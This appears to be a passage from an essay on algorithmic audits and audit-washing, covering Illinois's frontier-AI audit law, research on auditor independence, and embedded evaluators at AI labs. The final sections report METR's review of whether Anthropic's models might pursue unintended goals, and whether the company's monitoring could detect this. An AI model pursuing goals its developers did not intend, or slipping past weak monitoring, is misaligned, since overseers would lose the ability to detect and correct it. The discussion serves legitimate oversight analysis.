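Illinois and Connecticut have taken different approaches from New York City. Since January 2026, an Illinois law has made it a civil rights violation for employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating, an outcome the New York City law does not address. It also requires employers to notify employees when they use AI for employment purposes. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York City's framework but requires disclosure instead of bias audits. The Washington Legal Foundation points out that Connecticut courts may still consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases. Employers there will therefore have a reason to buy audits without a legal rule on what the audits must contain, which is close to the market Sloane described in 2021.

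### Audits of frontier AI developers

Illinois has meanwhile mandated audits in a very different industry. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, covers large frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, California and New York already had safety and reporting rules for such companies, but Illinois is the first state to make them hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move away from relying on developers' own reports.

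Sloane was writing about systems that score individuals, but her tests are still useful for frontier AI, because an audit of a large AI developer can also be vague or too friendly to the client.

Illinois is fairly clear that the audit's purpose is to check whether the developer has complied with the law. The standard is less clear. According to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), each developer must write, publish and follow its own framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, including those from its internal use of its models. Because the law sets the topics but leaves the plan to the developer, an auditor could find that a company had followed its plan even if the plan was too weak to prevent a disaster. HireVue's audit had a similar limit, since a finding that a product works "as advertised" depends on what the company chose to advertise.

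Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that legislators amended the bill to clarify auditors' qualifications, the content of the audit and the protection of trade secrets, after several parties, including the AI developer Anthropic, raised concerns. The Illinois law also has rules on auditors' access and on reporting, keeping and publishing the results. New York City requires auditors to be impartial but sets no professional qualifications.

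However, the developer still hires its own auditor, and the pressure to please the client could be even greater than in audits of hiring tools. The law applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Few frontier model developers have that much revenue, so an auditor who upset one client could lose a big part of the market.

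Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) puts these at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The higher figure is 0.6 per cent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. The audit requirement begins in January 2028.

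## How have researchers and auditors answered the critique?

Researchers who studied algorithmic audits after 2021 mostly shared Sloane's worries but disagreed about the remedy. Some proposed better rules for auditors, while others thought audits distracted from stronger laws. Auditors accepted parts of the criticism but defended the methods they sell.

### Who took the argument from Sloane?

Raji and colleagues cite Sloane's essay and her paper on hiring tools when they warn that a company can use even a well-executed audit "to disguise deeper failures". They give the example of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, which advertised its software as "100% accurate across all demographic groups" based on a method it credited to the American Civil Liberties Union. Even if the claim was true, it did not address the legal actions Clearview faced in California, Illinois and the European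 Union over how it had obtained people's photos.

Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, and Julia Trehu of the German Marshall Fund, a US think tank, also drew on Sloane. In *AI Audit Washing and Accountability* (2022), they call it "fanciful" to expect algorithmic audits, at this stage, to work like established financial audits. The German Marshall Fund's version, *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, cites Sloane's essay for the risk that a company will boast of an independent audit that was not really independent or was otherwise inadequate, and her hiring paper for the argument that audits can seem to validate pseudoscience.

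Two other well-known works reach similar conclusions without citing Sloane: *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, and *Algorithmic Accountability* (2023), by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the tech industry. AI Now's notes cite the survey and the think tank's paper, so Sloane may have influenced its report indirectly. But the general idea is much older than her essay. Both AI Now and Raji and colleagues cite Michael Power's 1997 book *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*.

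### How audit-washing works

The German Marshall Fund paper compares audit-washing to greenwashing, because a company "can claim credit without doing the work". In one of its examples, the US Federal Trade Commission often requires companies that settle privacy cases to get an outside assessment of their privacy programmes. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against it several times in the same period, including in cases suggesting that it had broken federal wiretapping laws. Such an assessment measures a company only against its own goals. Illinois's new audits of AI developers could have the same weakness, because the developers write their own safety plans.

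The paper's other main example, Facebook's civil rights audit, failed in a different way. It showed that an honest auditor is not enough if the company can ignore the findings. Facebook commissioned the audit in 2018 from a team led by Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union. In their final report in 2020, the auditors harshly criticized Facebook's handling of hate speech and election misinformation, so they were clearly willing to offend their client. But nobody could make Facebook act on the report, and Sheryl Sandberg, then its chief operating officer, said the company would not make every change the auditors called for.

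### Repairing audits

Auditors often have this problem, according to Costanza-Chock and colleagues. In September and October 2021 they surveyed 152 people with an interest in AI auditing, 56 of whom had worked on an audit. They also interviewed ten leading figures. Not every auditor answered every question, but the answers suggest a field with few shared methods and little power:

- 7 per cent used a standardised framework and set of tools.
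- 80 per cent had recommended changes that the client did not make.
- 65 per cent lacked a commitment from clients to fix problems within a set time.
- Of 43 auditors asked for a link to their audit process, seven gave any documentation and four gave results.

The small number of links partly reflects confidentiality agreements. Cathy O'Neil, whose firm ORCAA audited HireVue, told the researchers, "I can't demand [disclosure]. [Clients] simply won't hire me." A law requiring every company to disclose would solve that problem for her, because clients could not avoid disclosure by hiring another auditor.

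Among all respondents, 95 per cent wanted the law to require audits of at least high-stakes systems, and 82 per cent wanted mandatory disclosure of at least the main results. This is weaker evidence of a consensus than it looks. Most of the respondents were not auditors, and 95 of the 152 came through public appeals, including the newsletter of the Algorithmic Justice League, the campaign group that Joy Buolamwini founded. People who thought audits were a waste of time had little reason to respond. Auditors also stand to gain from a law that makes companies buy audits.

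Raji and colleagues looked for remedies in industries with a longer history of audits and identified five features that an audit system has to get right.

| Feature | What has to be decided | Evidence from other industries |
|---|---|---|
| Target and scope | Which systems to audit, and against what criteria | Complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes did at later inspections |
| Independence | Who chooses and pays the auditor | In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors were more accurate when a common fund paid them instead of the firm |
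| Privileges | What auditors may see, and how the law protects them | Auditors of factory working conditions missed major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews |
| Professional standards | Training, qualifications and methods | Food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60 per cent of the time about how to apply the health code; training and peer review made them more consistent |
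| Action afterwards | Who sees the results, and who must respond | Publishing food inspection results improved compliance in one study, but other studies found such schemes ineffective |

The evidence on independence is the most worrying for algorithmic audits. Car owners who can choose an inspector tend to choose a lenient one and are less likely to return to a station that fails them. Inspection firms that can sell the customer other services pass more cars that should fail. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, auditors were more lenient with factories they had inspected before. Requiring companies to change auditors regularly might reduce this leniency, but the evidence is mixed because a new auditor also has to learn how the company works.

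Raji and colleagues conclude that a company may in effect be auditing itself if it chooses and pays its auditor, controls the audit's scope and the auditor's access, and has to do little afterwards. They suggest that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay. They also propose an oversight board that could discipline auditors, and a register of audit results. Every system they studied in which companies choose and pay third-party auditors has a scheme for accrediting those auditors. New York City has no such scheme for its bias auditors.

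Their evidence comes from very different fields, and they acknowledge that it is selective. A factory's emissions are also easier to measure than the fairness of a hiring tool. But the financial pressure is much the same, so the findings on who pays for an audit probably apply to AI audits.

These reforms would do less about pseudoscience, because even a completely independent auditor might calculate only impact ratios if the law required nothing else. Raji and colleagues also advise auditors to ask narrower questions, such as whether an advertising platform breaks a particular part of the Fair Housing Act, instead of "Is there bias?" This would make findings easier to enforce. But unless the law also requires evidence that a tool works, narrower questions would make it easier to overlook one that doesn't.

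A Dutch audit described in the German Marshall Fund paper shows what a broader scope can achieve. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit, a public body, examined nine algorithms used by the government. It checked them against a published framework covering management, data, privacy, IT security and ethics, and asked how officials had decided to use each algorithm and what they did with its output. Six of the nine failed. A public auditor with published criteria was therefore able to identify clear failures, though private companies might be less willing than government agencies to share their data.

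### Is a written standard enough?

In the 2021 survey, 47 per cent of respondents wanted the law to define an audit explicitly, and 53 per cent wanted only standards and guidelines. Liz O'Sullivan, by then chief executive of the auditing firm Parity, feared that a law requiring audits would attract "disingenuous businesses". O'Neil was more worried that the meaning of an audit would be "codified in various contexts" and become "too narrow". New York City's law, passed a few weeks after the survey closed, supports O'Neil's fear, since it reduced the required audit largely to a set of ratios.

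The European Union left auditors more freedom. Its Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to have a yearly independent audit of their compliance with the law, including their duty to assess the risks they create. Goodman and Trehu pointed out in 2022 that the auditors would not have to assess those risks themselves, and that the consulting firm Deloitte already expected auditors and their clients to work out a method. Srba (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, examined the reports that followed and found significant inconsistencies in both methods and results. These inconsistencies made it hard for readers to compare the audits, which also lacked techniques advanced enough to test complex algorithms.

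One possible answer to the critique is a detailed technical standard for audits. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) examines such a standard for probabilistic genotyping software, which forensic laboratories use to estimate how strongly a DNA sample, often a mixture from several people, points to a particular suspect. A mistake could help convict an innocent person, so there is a strong case for careful checks. The study found that an audit could be read as meeting it without producing the results the standard's writers intended.

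The study treats this as a cause of audit-washing. If a standard is loose enough for a poor audit to comply, "we met the standard" sounds more impressive than "we had an audit", even when the work is no better. Sloane complained in 2021 that audits had no clear definition, and this case suggests that having one can sometimes make a weak audit more convincing. The standard was still useful, because without it nobody could have shown that the audits fell short of what its drafters wanted.

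In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, David Manheim and colleagues (2025) propose a permanent board to update standards and auditing methods as AI changes. They argue that producing more standards can do harm if the standards are inconsistent and people ignore them. A board could close a loophole like the one in the DNA standard after the first bad audits, if someone checked the audits and the industry did not control the board.

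### The case against relying on audits

The AI Now Institute objects to the whole strategy of auditing. It argues that audits are procedural, because they require a company to inspect, document or disclose something but not to stop doing anything. Large companies can treat this as a cost of doing business, while the work of finding harm falls on researchers and affected communities, who have far less money. AI Now prefers "bright-line rules", meaning clear limits on what companies may do. It also sees more promise in investigations by regulators, who can check whether a company has broken a specific law and question its executives.

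AI Now's main evidence is that the industry likes audits. Microsoft, Google, Meta, IBM and others have promoted their own auditing tools. At a congressional hearing in 2022, a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce backed voluntary frameworks and said, "We believe it's premature to get into prescriptive regulation." This shows that business groups preferred voluntary measures to binding rules, but mandatory audits are binding rules too. AI Now's argument is stronger against companies auditing themselves, because they can stop whenever they want. Twitter dissolved its AI ethics team after Elon Musk took over, and Microsoft laid off one of its AI ethics teams in March 2023.

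It is harder to show that audits have displaced stronger laws. In New York City, the best example in this debate, civil rights groups asked for a moratorium on hiring tools and the council passed an audit law instead. But nobody knows whether the council would have agreed to a moratorium without the option of audits.

Audits have also helped bring about restrictions. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photo. They chose the question themselves and did not need a client's permission to publish the results. According to Raji and colleagues, the US government's regular tests of facial recognition had failed to measure differences between demographic groups before *Gender Shades*. A government test in 2019 found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African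 American people than white men. Raji and colleagues credit work by outsiders with voluntary moratoriums, lawsuits and recalls. AI Now also calls such audits "pivotal", so its objection is to audits that the industry controls.

*Fairness Audits as Theater*, a 2026 essay in ICLR Blogposts, adds that people harmed by a system may find it harder to complain once an audit is complete, because the audit becomes "a defense against further scrutiny". This is close to Sloane's worry about legitimacy. The argument is plausible and fits the sweeping claims that some vendors made about their New York audits. Researchers could test it directly by showing employers or judges the same tool with and without an audit report and seeing whether the report makes them trust it more.

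### What auditors say

Some auditors think AI audits should follow financial auditing more closely. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Khoa Lam and colleagues (2024) propose a "criterion audit", in which an outside auditor checks a company against criteria set in advance. They use New York City's law as their example. Several of them worked for BABL AI, one of the three firms that wrote most of the published audits under that law, so they were describing a service their employer sold. The method would make audits more consistent, but it would not broaden narrow criteria such as New York's.

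In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need to see inside a system, not just give it inputs and study the outputs. O'Neil disagreed in *black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe. She wrote that explanations of how algorithms work are "almost always nonsense", and that auditors should instead test for meaningful harm to the people affected. Casper and colleagues had also objected that outside tests give little help with fixing a system. She answered that fixing it is not the auditor's job. An auditor who is also paid for repairs has a reason to find problems, or to find only the ones that are easy to fix.

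O'Neil has a commercial interest here too, since ORCAA sells audits and critics had faulted its HireVue audit for not examining the company's data and models. But other evidence partly supports her. Sloane and her co-authors showed, without seeing any code, that two personality tests gave unstable scores. The evidence on car inspections also supports keeping audits separate from other paid services. In the 2021 survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 74 per cent of respondents disagreed that bias audits should focus on unequal outcomes and not worry about the code and methodology. Only 33 per cent of in-house auditors and 38 per cent of third-party auditors disagreed, but there were only about a dozen of each, so the figures for auditors are very rough.

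O'Neil's approach could expose a worthless hiring tool if auditors counted it as harm when a meaningless score keeps a good candidate from getting a job. Auditors might be able to prove this harm without the tool's code, but they would need employers' records of how people performed.

O'Neil makes her living from audits but does not claim that they always help. In a May 2026 episode of the Lawfare podcast *Scaling Laws*, she and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier discuss why auditing cannot be a checklist, where it can improve results and where it risks giving people a false sense of security (Frazier and O'Neil, 2026). That last point is very close to Sloane's.

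### Assessors inside AI companies

Frontier AI developers have recently given some outsiders much more access than hiring-tool vendors usually do. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, now had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

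These arrangements are stronger on access than on independence. Anthropic and OpenAI both chose their assessors. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but a government regulator sends those examiners, and the bank cannot choose them. METR also works with both companies, so it could lose access to two of the most important developers if it fell out with them.

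METR has nevertheless shown that it will criticise a company that gives it access. On 20 October 2026, five days after Anthropic's announcement, it published a review of the company's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

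This result is much better than Sloane's critique would lead one to expect from an invited assessor. METR questioned the company's reasoning as well as its conclusion, whereas the audits of HireVue and Pymetrics did not question the science behind those companies' products. A company could still quote only METR's agreement that the risk was low, much as HireVue quoted the most flattering line of its audit, but this time anyone can read the criticism. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish, so they may not be able to speak as frankly.
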